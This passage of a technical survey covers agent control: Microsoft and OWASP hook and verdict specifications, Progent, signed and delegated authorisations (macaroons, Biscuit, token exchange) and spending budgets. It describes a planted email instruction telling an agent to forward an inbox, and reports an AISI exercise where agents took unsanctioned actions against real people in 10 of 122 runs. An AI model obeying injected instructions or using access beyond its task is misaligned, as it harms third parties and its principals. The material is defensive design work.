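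Microsoft announced four verdicts: allow, warn, deny and escalate. A warning lets the action proceed but records the concern. Escalation sends the action for approval, and the host must block it if there is nobody to approve it. Microsoft's later documentation, *Agent Control Specification*, adds a fifth verdict, transform, which replaces the item with an altered version.

Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* demonstrates three of these with an email tool. An ordinary message goes out unchanged, a message containing a tracking token goes out with the token redacted, and a message to an outside partner is blocked. The developer then points the settings at a tool name that does not exist, and the engine blocks the call because any failure in the engine produces "deny". The engine therefore fails closed, but the tutorial's policy does not block by default. It starts from "allow" and blocks only one outside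 domain, so a message to any other outside address would go through.

OWASP's Agent Control Standard is built on hooks, which are pieces of code that the host runs at set moments and that can hold up the next step. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026), written for Pillar Security, a founding contributor to the standard, explains that the host consults a separate program, the Guardian Agent, at each hook. The Guardian Agent can return one of five dispositions: allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. It doesn't need to contain a model, and the project's own example is a simple deterministic script.

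A May 2026 draft of OWASP's Agent Control Standard lists 16 hooks and requires a host to support at least six of them. Some hooks, such as those for writing to memory and starting a sub-agent, have no counterpart in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification. None of the 16 corresponds to Microsoft's points before and after each model call.

OWASP's Agent Control Standard specifies the messages between host and guardian, so that separate companies can supply the host and the guardian, while Microsoft's Agent Control Specification comes with an engine that the host loads. Microsoft shows that a Python host and a Node host give the same verdict from the same files, but both run the same core code, so this is weak evidence that an independently written engine would give the same verdict.

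They differ most when no verdict arrives. Microsoft's engine blocks the action. In June 2026, the default in OWASP's Agent Control Standard was to proceed and write an audit record, according to a contributor, bar-capsule (2026), in *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations*. A company that wanted its agents to fail closed had to choose that setting. Under the defaults, an outage that would stop agents using Microsoft's engine would let agents using the OWASP standard keep acting without a verdict.

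The contributor had written adapters that connect three existing agent products to a guardian. A reviewer found that two of them let an action proceed if the guardian returned an unrecognised verdict. All three also sent messages in the wrong format, and the tests passed because the example guardian was written for the same wrong format. bar-capsule fixed both faults within days and added tests against the published message schemas.

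The verdicts of the three specifications match only in part:

| Intended outcome | AuthZEN's Authorization API | Microsoft's Agent Control Specification | OWASP's Agent Control Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | true | allow | allow |
| Go ahead with a warning | true, with a note in the optional context | warn | No equivalent |
| Go ahead in altered form | No equivalent | transform | modify |
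| Wait for approval | false, with a hint in the optional context | escalate | ask or defer |
| Wait for more information | No equivalent | No equivalent | defer |
| Block | false | deny | deny |

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, recommends connecting AuthZEN's API with OWASP's Agent Control Standard, since AuthZEN covers the decision and the standard covers the hooks. The verdicts would then have to be translated. Suppose A's policy sends orders above 500 dollars to a manager, but the enforcement point accepts only true or false. Translating the verdict as "true" lets the order skip the manager, while "false" blocks an order that the manager might have approved, and the agent may treat the refusal as final. Redaction raises a similar problem, because "true" sends the tracking token and "false" stops a harmless message. A cautious translator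 would turn everything except "allow" and "warn" into "false", losing the finer distinctions.

Translating between the two specifications called ACS is also unreliable, even where their verdicts look alike. In OWASP's Agent Control Standard, further context, a person's approval or a timeout can resolve a deferred action. One contributor to the standard warned that the text does not specify how the exchange continues after a deferral, so two conforming implementations would not work together on deferred actions. A separate proposal would make "modify" optional, so a guardian could not rely on every host to redact a message.

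### Progent: writing the rules for each task

All three specifications leave the rules for someone else to write. A rule loose enough to allow every task an agent might perform will not stop many attacks, and people don't want to write new rules for each request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write these rules and ordinary software to enforce them.

A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. One rule might allow "create_order" if the seller is on a given list and the amount is at most 500 dollars. Progent checks each call without using a model. It tries the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither.

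The model writes the first rules from the user's request, before it has read any outside material. In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools to read emails and post messages. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent finishes the summary.

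An attacker might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A change from *P* to *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. To tell which it is, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver in effect looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. Replacing Alice with Bob as the permitted recipient counts as an expansion, although the number of recipients stays the same. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement: between approvals, the set of calls open to the agent can only shrink.

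Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without it. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

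Both headline figures come from a configuration that approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. They show that a model can write good rules, but they barely test the guarantee, which depends on somebody refusing bad expansions. On AgentDojo, rules written from the user's request alone and never updated cut the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. The main tests used GPT-4o, which is well behind current models at both acting as an agent and writing rules.

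*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that a malicious tool result could lead the update step to relax those rules. The solver detects any relaxation, but a reviewer may still approve it. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permitted calls. If a product page persuades the purchasing agent to choose an approved seller's overpriced paper, the order breaks no rule. The conditions also refer only to the current call's arguments, so a weekly budget needs a separate counter.

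### Permission to call a tool and permission for its effects

Systems that check tool calls rely on the tool's name and arguments, which often describe only part of what the call will do. A call to "create_order" for $60 of paper charges a card, but it may also give the seller an employee's name and address, start a monthly subscription, or add the buyer to a mailing list. A rule that permits the call permits all of these effects, whether or not the buyer intended them.

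Zhou and Zhang distinguish permission from authority. A permission covers a specific operation, while authority is the full range of resources a principal may use and effects it may produce. In one of their examples, an agent must prepare a report from approved records. It can process them on its own machine or send them to a hosted service. Both routes produce the same report, but the second discloses the records to another company. Wei and Xiong use a similar case to show that even the minimum permissions for an agent's plan can be excessive, because the agent could have chosen a plan that needed fewer.

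A restriction can also get lost between systems, as A's list of approved sellers did. In Wei and Xiong's example, the instruction to send a particular summary to Alice is reduced to a credential that lets the agent send mail, and then to a check that the credential is valid. No system checks that the message is the summary or that the recipient is Alice.

Bhushan distinguishes a containment failure, in which an agent breaks through a barrier, from an authority failure, in which it uses access it already has to go beyond its task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in a cybersecurity exercise. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), an agent used that access for unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

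One remedy is to build narrower tools. A "reorder_paper" tool with a fixed seller, address and maximum quantity can do little besides order paper, so permitting an agent to call it is nearly the same as permitting its effects. This works for routine jobs, but an agent limited to such tools loses much of the flexibility that companies want from agents.

Wei and Xiong propose expressing authority directly as a set of effects: which resources the agent may read, which data it may disclose and to whom, what it may change and how much it may spend. Each tool would need an effect contract stating what a call to it does, an idea they take from Zhou and Zhang. For "create_order", the contract would list the charge, the personal details that go to the seller and any commitment to future payments. An enforcement point could then compare the list with A's limits and refuse an order that began a subscription.

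They prove that such checks are sound if the contracts are true, but they have not yet measured the design in operation. That condition is hard to meet when the tool belongs to another company. If C runs the order tool, C is also the obvious party to write its contract, and the tool's behaviour can change while its name and parameters stay the same. A would have to recheck the contract with every new version, and C would have to announce each one.

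## Signed authorisations and delegation

When B's agent paid 900 dollars to a seller outside A's list, the token it used contained nothing about sellers. If A had written the list into the token and signed it, C's payment software could have applied the restriction without contacting A. Such a token is a signed authorisation, a statement by one party that another may perform certain actions under stated conditions. B's agent may also use a helper for some of the payments. Passing authority to the helper is called delegation. Attenuation means narrowing that authority as it is passed on, so that the helper never holds more than B's agent did.

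### What a signed authorisation must state

A's authorisation for B's agent needs eight items.

| Item | In A's authorisation | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Company A | C would not know whose public key to check |
| Holder | B's agent, identified by its public key | Anyone with a copy could pay |
| Action | Pay | A token meant for reading the balance could serve for payments |
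| Resource | A's account at C | B's agent could draw on A's other accounts |
| Conditions | Sellers 17 and 22 only, at most 500 dollars a payment | B's agent could pay anyone any amount |
| Expiry | Friday, 18:00 UTC | A forgotten copy could still work years later |
| Audience | C's payment service | A second payment service could accept it too |
| Unique number | A long random identifier | C could not recognise a repeat or cancel this authorisation alone |

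*Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (Kroehl, 2026) groups most of these items into three blocks: a mandate listing the permitted actions, the constraints on those actions, and the period of validity. It is one author's draft, not an agreed standard, and expires in March 2027 unless he renews it.

A signed authorisation states what B's agent may do, while a proof of identity establishes only that the caller is B's agent, and a receipt records afterwards that the agent paid 420 dollars on Friday. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) separates these functions as authorisation, authentication and auditability, respectively. All three documents can use the same format and kind of signature, so careless software may accept one in place of another. Kroehl's draft reduces this risk by having each key registered for a purpose, so that a key registered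 only for signing authorisations cannot prove that an agent is present.

### What the verifier checks

When B's agent presents the authorisation, C's software should work through these checks and refuse the payment at the first failure:

1. The signature is valid, and the signer is entitled to grant access to this account.
2. Every required item is present and in the right format.
3. The current time falls within the period of validity.
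4. The authorisation is meant for C, and the caller is the holder it names.
5. The issuer has not withdrawn it and, if it allows only one use, nobody has used it before.
6. The action, the account and every condition match the payment that the agent is requesting.

The first four follow the order in Kroehl's draft, although he puts the audience in the holder's proof rather than in the authorisation. The signature comes first because, until C has verified it, anyone could have written the expiry date and the seller list. Ganesan's *Agent Authenticator* (2026) starts by looking up the agent's credential in the service's own records. That also works, because the service stored the agent's public key when the agent registered.

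To check for earlier use, the service must keep a record of used numbers. If C runs its payment service on ten machines that do not share this record, someone could use a single-use authorisation once on each. The service must also look up a number and record it in one indivisible step. Otherwise two machines could both find the number unused and both pay. Kroehl requires a service that cannot keep such records to reject all single-use authorisations.

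### Bearer tokens and key-bound tokens

Many agents depend on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, the web's usual system for giving a program limited access to an account. In 2025, malicious versions of the Nx software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using the AI tools installed there to search for them.

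A key-bound token names its holder's public key. In Kroehl's draft, C tests for the matching private key by sending the agent's software a fresh random value. The software signs this value together with the time, C's name and the authorisation's unique number. A thief who has copied only the token cannot produce that signature. Someone who records the reply cannot reuse it later, at another service or with another authorisation. DPoP, an extension to OAuth, also binds a token to a key that the client holds.

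Key binding does not stop prompt injection, because B's software will sign a manipulated request as it would any other. Ganesan's design limits the damage by taking the service's address from the live network connection rather than from the model, so an agent lured to an attacker's site cannot obtain a signature that works elsewhere. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

Key binding also makes delegation harder. B's agent could copy a bearer token for its helper, but a key-bound token is useless to the helper unless someone produces a version that names the helper's key.

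### Narrowing through a server

In OAuth, an authorisation server issues tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) sets out how a program can exchange one token for another. The specification, RFC 8693, is on the internet standards track.

Suppose A's token permits payments to any approved seller, but B's agent should be able to pay only seller 17. The software sends the server A's token (the subject token), a token that identifies B's agent (the actor token) and a description of the access requested. The server checks both tokens against its rules and issues a new one, limited to seller 17. According to Descope's *OAuth Token Exchange*, a request with only the subject token produces impersonation, so C sees only A and cannot tell that B's agent is involved. Adding the actor token enables delegation, and the new token can identify both A and B's agent. A's original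 token can also list in advance who may exchange it.

Every delegation goes through the server, which can refuse the next one if A withdraws the authority. But the server has to be reachable whenever an agent delegates, and C has to trust it. If B's agent brings in a helper at night, A's server must be running and must have a rule that covers the helper. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, objects that each organisation needs its own authorisation server, and that servers can't verify one another's tokens without a prior arrangement.

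He overstates the problem when he also objects that an exchanged token has no record of the original chain. The token can name both A and B's agent, and the specification lets a server list earlier actors for information. In practice, however, deployments represent the actor inconsistently and rely on their own conventions, which is why McGuinness drafted a common format in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain of agents trace the authority back to the person who gave it.

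### Narrowing without a server

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can add restrictions to without contacting anyone. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature is computed with HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short value. Anyone with the key and the message can recompute the value, but nobody can work out the key from the value.

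The service that will eventually check the macaroon starts the chain with a secret root key *K*, so that *sig*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *identifier*). Each caveat then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

*sig*ᵢ = HMAC(*sig*ᵢ₋₁, *caveat*ᵢ).

In the purchasing example, C issues a macaroon for A's account. A adds two caveats before passing it to B's agent, which adds one more for its helper:

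```
C:  sig0 = HMAC(K,    "account-A-0412")
A:  sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "seller in {17, 22}")
A:  sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "amount_cents <= 50000")
B:  sig3 = HMAC(sig2, "amount_cents <= 20000")
```

A macaroon contains only the last signature in the chain. B's agent receives the identifier, A's two caveats and *sig*₂, and its helper receives all three caveats and *sig*₃. When the helper requests a payment, C starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with *sig*₃. C then tests every caveat against the payment. A request for 900 dollars to an unlisted seller fails all three caveats.

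B's agent can add a caveat because it has *sig*₂, which is the key for the next step. To remove the 500-dollar limit, it would have to present *sig*₁, which it cannot calculate from *sig*₂. To remove the seller list and keep the limit, it would need HMAC(*sig*₀, "amount_cents <= 50000"), but it never received *sig*₀. Adding a looser caveat, such as a 900-dollar limit, has no effect because every caveat must hold. The protection depends on A keeping earlier versions of the macaroon private, because B's agent could pay anyone if it obtained the macaroon as C first issued it.

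Macaroons have two main weaknesses. They are bearer tokens unless a caveat ties them to a particular user or device. Checking one also requires the root key, so B cannot verify A's macaroon before starting work, and any other company that has the key from C could forge new ones. López-Alt (2013) studied the construction formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*. Macaroons still have no official standard, which Madden (2024) lists in *Macaroons* among the reasons not to use them.

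Biscuit, a later token format, uses public-key signatures instead. Each block of restrictions contains a new public key, and the holder receives the matching private key, which it can use to sign the next block. B's agent cannot remove A's last block because it never received the private key that signed it. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify the whole chain but cannot use that key to forge a token.

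| | Token exchange | Macaroons | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the authority | An authorisation server | The holder | The holder |
| Contact needed to delegate | The server, each time | None | None |
| Who can verify the token | Services that trust the server | Whoever has the root key | Anyone with the issuer's public key |
| Status | Standards-track specification | No standard | Published token format |

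### What C must understand

The chain delivers A's caveat to C intact, but C still has to interpret it. To apply "amount_cents <= 50000", C must find the amount in the payment request and know its currency and whether it includes tax and delivery. To apply the seller list, C must identify each seller by the same number as A does. C does not need to know why A set the limit, who added it or how A's finance department writes its rules.

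If C cannot evaluate a caveat, it must refuse the payment, since ignoring the caveat would remove the limit. In Kroehl's draft, a service may ignore an unknown constraint only if the issuer has marked it as optional. The draft also defines a small language with three kinds of test: a value must match exactly, appear in a list or fall within a range of whole numbers. A missing value fails the test. These restrictions are meant to ensure that two independent verifiers always reach the same result.

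Signed authorisations do not define the terms they use. Kroehl's shared vocabulary has six actions (read, write, delete, pay, invoke and delegate), and he leaves the rest to each industry. Madhira (2026), in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, similarly finds that existing frameworks can carry detailed restrictions but generally do not define a shared way to evaluate them.

Designs that compare each authorisation with the one before it need still more agreement. For example, C may have to decide whether a limit of 450 euros is narrower than one of 500 dollars. Kroehl's draft requires C to reject a delegated authorisation in another currency unless an explicit conversion policy exists. Macaroons avoid the comparison because C checks the payment against each limit separately, and the payment must satisfy both.

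Macaroons also let A keep a complicated rule in its own system. A third-party caveat requires the holder to fetch a fresh proof from another service. A could require such a proof from its own purchasing system, which would check the seller against the current list. C would then need only a valid proof from A's system and would not have to process the rule itself. A could change the list daily, but its system would have to be online for every payment.

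### Delegation designs for agents

South and colleagues apply these ideas to a person who delegates to an agent. Their design builds on OpenID Connect, the login system on top of OAuth. The person logs in with an identity provider and registers the agent there. The design uses three tokens. The first identifies the person, and the second identifies the agent and may include its capabilities and limitations. The third is the delegation token, which the person signs. It refers to the other two and sets out the agent's permissions and when they expire. A service can verify all three through the identity provider.

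South and colleagues recommend expressing the permissions as lists of resources, such as files and web addresses, because ordinary software can enforce those. A language model may translate a request like "read the project folders but not the financial ones" into such a list for the person to review. They present this as a framework and leave tests of the translation to future work. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a later proposal, covers longer delegation chains and requires services to validate every step and confirm that no step expands the permissions.

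Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) has working code. For a single step, it uses an ordinary signed token. For longer chains, it uses Biscuit and adds rules for carrying the token in MCP and A2A messages and a way to look up an agent's public key. The Biscuit token's first block sets the permissions, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. Each later block names the next agent, narrows the permissions and states the purpose. The agent that completes the work can add a signed report of the result and its cost. By default, nobody else verifies this report.

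In Prakash's measurements, each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and verifying a chain of five took less than a millisecond. In a test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, creating, delegating and verifying the token took 2.35 of the 2,749 milliseconds, or 0.086%. Speed is therefore no reason to avoid these checks, although all the measurements come from one machine and leave out delays on a real network.

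AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in a security test. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six types of attack and missed two: a delegation beyond the permitted number and a delegation with no stated purpose. AIP's result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Prakash repeated each type 100 times, and each type corresponds to a rule that AIP was built to check. An agent could satisfy the purpose rule with a single meaningless word.

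Prakash calls the narrowing of permissions a cryptographic guarantee. The signatures keep the blocks intact, but C's software still has to evaluate every block, and he acknowledges that AIP cannot force a dishonest verifier to do so. AIP also does not prevent someone from replaying a captured token before it expires, and its verifier does not add up what an agent has spent.

### Payment mandates

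A payment mandate is a signed authorisation for a purchase. If a manager at A signs a mandate for twelve boxes of paper from seller 17 at 600 dollars, the agent cannot change the seller or the price without invalidating the signature. The seller and the payment company can each check the signature, and A can use the mandate as evidence in a dispute.

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports that the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, has separate signed mandates for the checkout and the payment, along with receipts. Researchers have examined version 0.2 for possible attacks, and others have proposed extra checks when an agent uses a mandate, to prevent replay and tie the mandate to its context. AP2 therefore has an identifiable format to build on, but it is not yet as stable as one would expect of a version 1.0.

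Ganesan proposes mandates for agents' work in general. A person approves a mandate with a passkey, which many people already use to log in with a fingerprint or face scan. The device signs a short digest of the mandate, so existing passkeys would work unchanged. The signature shows only that someone approved the terms, which may still be bad.

### Authority that an agent acquires

An agent can also obtain authority that its principal never gave it. Suppose B's agent opens a trade account with seller 17 to see wholesale prices, and the account comes with $5,000 of credit. The agent can now place orders without C, so the caveats in A's token don't apply to those orders.

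Checks on the transaction can miss this kind of change. In an example from Zhu and Wang, an agent is allowed to spend 20 dollars on one isolated cloud computer with read-only access. The price, order and delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with administrator credentials. Buying a harmless machine could have produced the same transaction record, so a check limited to that record cannot detect the problem. A budget also doesn't restrict free accounts, and an agent may keep the credentials after a refund.

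Amazon's cloud service already deals with one case by separating permission to start a computer from permission to give it a particular role. Zhu and Wang propose a more general procedure. A broker sends the agent's order and quarantines whatever comes back so that the agent cannot use it. Software then reads the provider's records to find out what the new resource can do. The broker activates the resource only if it stays within the limits of the task when combined with everything the agent already has. A rule might allow an agent to read sensitive files or to publish on the web, but not both. After activation, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker, never the credential itself.

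A reference model of the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In 18 further tests with software containers, the two harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started an unauthorised container. The researchers wrote these cases themselves, and their proofs assume that every acquisition passes through the broker and that the provider's records are complete. An agent that opens a trade account by filling in a web form could break both assumptions.

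### Replacing a signature algorithm

All the public-key designs above depend on signatures that nobody can forge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

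AIP and Kroehl's envelope both require Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm that is not post-quantum. It is unclear from the announcement whether Ed25519 is among the affected algorithms. If it is, neither specification offers another algorithm to switch to. Prakash chose a single algorithm for simplicity and left alternatives to a future version.

To make signature algorithms replaceable, a standard would need a field that identifies the algorithm, and each verifier would need its own list of those it accepts. A verifier that trusted the field alone would let an attacker choose the weakest algorithm. Companies also have to coordinate the change. If B still signs with the old algorithm, C must either keep accepting it or refuse B's delegations. Tokens can expire within an hour, but a signed mandate that A keeps as evidence has to remain hard to forge for years.

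Systems may need to replace their signature scheme more than once. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum attacks. The attack did not affect any production system.

ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, also has much larger signatures. Even its smallest version, ML-DSA-44, has signatures about 38 times the size of Ed25519's. A chain of five delegations contains six signatures, one for the original authorisation and one for each delegation, and in Biscuit it also contains six public keys.

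| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|
| One signature | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| One public key | 32 bytes | 1,312 bytes |
| Six signatures | 384 bytes | 14,520 bytes |
| Six signatures and six public keys | 576 bytes | 22,392 bytes |

Prakash's largest token with five delegations was 2,448 bytes, well within the 8-kilobyte limit he gives for web request headers. With ML-DSA-44, it would grow to about 24,000 bytes. AIP lets an agent send a reference instead of a large token, but the service must then fetch the token, so it can no longer verify the request on its own. Token exchange is less affected because the server signs each new token afresh, so a token needs only one signature regardless of how many agents came before. A macaroon also keeps a single short value, which Birgisson and colleagues suggest cutting to 16 bytes, but only a service with the root key can check it.

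## Quotas, rate limits and budgets

The 500-dollar caveat in A's macaroon applies to each payment separately. To limit the total, somebody has to keep a running count of what has been spent. A quota is a limit on such a total, whether in calls, model tokens, money or computation. Whether a quota works depends on who keeps the count, when they update it and whether it includes all of the spending.

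### Four kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | When capacity returns |
|---|---|---|
| Total use | 100 paid searches for one task, or a credential that lapses after three uses | Only if someone grants more |
| Use per unit of time (a rate limit) | 5 calls a second | As time passes |
| Simultaneous use | 2 tools running at once | When a running job ends |
| Money | 2,000 dollars a week | When a new period starts or a seller gives a refund |

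Spending needs its own limit because two actions of the same kind can cost very different amounts, and the agent may learn the cost only afterwards. A limit on calls is a poor substitute. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested a retrying agent under several frameworks that cap the number of steps, and found overshoots of up to 1,395% of a small dollar cap. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compared eight major agent frameworks and found that all of them could limit steps and running time, but none had a built-in cost budget.

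### The token bucket

Rate limiters often use an algorithm called the token bucket. Its "tokens" are neither signed documents nor pieces of text, only units in a counter. The bucket has a capacity and refills at a steady rate. Each call removes one token, and the limiter blocks a call that finds the bucket empty. Before each call, the limiter updates the count:

*tokens* = min(*capacity*, *previous tokens* + *rate* × *seconds elapsed*).

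Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification, requires this algorithm. Its default for the least trusted agents is a rate of 5 tokens a second and a capacity of 10. With those values, a run could go like this:

| Time | Tokens after refill | Calls attempted | Calls allowed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 10 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 s | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
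| 1.0 s | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4.0 s | 10 (the refill would give 17) | 4 | 4 | 6 |

In any period of *T* seconds, the bucket allows at most 10 + 5*T* calls. That is 432,010 calls in a day, or about 4,320 dollars if each call costs a cent, so a rate limit slows spending but does not cap the total. It doesn't cap simultaneous work either. If each call takes a minute, about 300 could be running after the first minute. Microsoft therefore separately limits these agents to two tools at a time.

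The same formula shows that A's weekly budget is ambiguous. A bucket that holds 2,000 dollars and refills by 2,000 dollars a week allows up to 4,000 dollars in seven days, because the agent can spend the full bucket at once and then spend the refill as it arrives. A budget that resets each calendar week also allows this, since the agent can spend 2,000 dollars on Sunday night and 2,000 more on Monday morning. Only a rolling total keeps every seven-day period within 2,000 dollars, and it requires the service to store the time and amount of each payment for a week. Companies could describe all three as "2,000 dollars a week", so a standard would need a different name for each.

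### Reserve, act and settle

Suppose A runs two purchasing agents on the same weekly budget. They have spent 1,500 dollars, and each is about to place a 400-dollar order.

| Step | What happens | Recorded spending | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 reads the total and finds that 1,500 + 400 is within the limit | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2 | Agent 2 reads the same total and reaches the same result | 1,500 | 1,500 |
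| 3 | Agent 1 pays 400 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| 4 | Agent 2 pays 400 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| 5 | Agent 1 records a new total of 1,900 | 1,900 | 2,300 |
| 6 | Agent 2 also records 1,900 | 1,900 | 2,300 |

The agents have overspent by 300 dollars, and the record shows 100 dollars left.

To prevent this, the host first reserves the most that the action could cost, checking the balance and subtracting the amount in one indivisible operation. After the agent acts, the host settles by replacing the reservation with the actual cost and returning the difference. In the example, agent 1's reservation of $400 leaves $100 available, so the host blocks agent 2. If the seller gives a discount and charges $380, settlement returns $20, leaving $120 for agent 2.

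At every moment,

*available* + *reserved* + *spent* = *limit*.

As long as no action costs more than its reservation, settlement never pushes spending over the limit.

### Overruns in practice

Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026, across 21 agent frameworks, in which agents ran up unintended costs. The largest reported loss was about 2,150 dollars. He selected popular GitHub projects that offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway costs, then searched their fault reports for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". He kept 110 of the 167 candidates he found. Apart from the 63 incidents, most were cases where maintainers acknowledged that a spending control was missing or users asked for one. A second person classified the cases independently and largely agreed with him (Cohen's kappa was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

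The collection shows that overruns recur in projects built by different people, but it cannot measure how common they are. Khan selected projects partly because they had reported overruns, had no count of the agent runs that went well, and did not include closed commercial products. He also examined 20 popular projects chosen without cost-related keywords and found candidate cases in 12, but this does not show what share of runs overspend.

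Khan also reproduced the race between agents that share a balance. Three agents had a joint cap of 60 units, worth 0.06 cents, and each made one model call that cost 23 units. With an unlocked counter, all three checks passed before any agent had recorded its cost, and the agents spent 69 units in all 30 trials. Four corrected versions never exceeded the cap in 30 trials each. Two used a lock, which makes the other agents wait while one checks the balance and reserves units. The other two gave each agent its own share in advance, using a type in the Rust programming language. Rust's compiler rejects a program that copies such a budget or uses it after passing it on, so a programmer cannot introduce the race by forgetting a lock. Khan set the model to answer almost identically each time, so the trials show that the race can occur but not how often it would in ordinary use.

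The disciplined versions also blocked calls that the budget could have covered. Each call reserved 31 of the 60 units, so under a lock only one agent could proceed, although two calls would actually have used 46. Dividing the budget into three shares of 20 blocked all three agents. When Khan raised the cap to 100, each share was large enough and all three calls went through.

Reserving too much is hard to avoid with model calls because nobody knows the length of a model's answer, and therefore its price, in advance. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. In a live test with a cap of five cents, the program completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 with almost a cent unspent. A more exact method runs the text through the model's own tokenizer, which splits it into the fragments (model tokens) that providers bill for. This brings the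 reservation close to the real cost but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Reasoning models, which include many current models, can break the guarantee. Before answering, they generate text that the user never sees. Providers bill for these hidden tokens, and there can be 5 to 50 times as many of them as visible ones. According to Khan, the caller's limit on output length doesn't cover them, so a call can cost more than its reservation. For such models, he recommends using the provider's own controls on reasoning as the main limit and the budget as a second layer.

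A budget for model calls also depends on the provider's meter. Khan simulated a provider that reported half of the true usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the limit while the ledger showed nothing wrong. When the provider reported a fifth of the true usage, every session exceeded the limit, by 138% on average. Correcting the ledger against the real bill after every three calls cut the average overrun to 23%.

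### Payments with an unknown outcome

The host can't settle a payment until it knows whether the payment went through. Suppose A's host reserves 400 dollars and sends a payment to C but gets no reply. If the host releases the money after a minute, an agent may spend it before C completes the first payment. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with two workers, each allowed one payment. The first worker pays. The second sends its payment but gets no reply, so the controller returns its allowance as unused, and the first worker spends that too. The delayed payment then goes through, so the workers have made three payments when only two were allowed.

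In their design, an uncertain payment counts against the budget until the receiving side confirms the payment or proves that it did not and will not happen, or until the payer permanently writes the amount off. A timeout alone never frees the money, so some of it may stay locked for good. Each request also has a fixed identifier, so that a service receiving it twice pays only once. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies a similar rule after a crash. The software marks the action's outcome as unknown and does not blindly repeat it.

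Zhu and Wang's protocol stayed within its limit in every combination of crashes, repeated messages and late payments that they tested. A would get the same protection only if every payment passed through a gateway that follows the protocol and C provided a reliable way to look up a payment by its identifier.

They also prove that a shared balance cannot stay fully available when the network fails. If two agents lose contact with each other and with the counter, neither can tell whether the other has spent the last dollar. Both can keep working only if A gave each an exclusive share of the balance beforehand.

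### Splitting a budget among agents

Narrowing a token does not split a budget. If B's agent has a 500-dollar allowance and issues each of two helpers a token for 300, both tokens are narrower than the original, but together they permit 600 dollars. The shares *b*₁ to *b*ₙ must instead satisfy

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*,

where *B* is what the parent has left. The simplest way to ensure this is to subtract each share from the parent's balance when handing it over.

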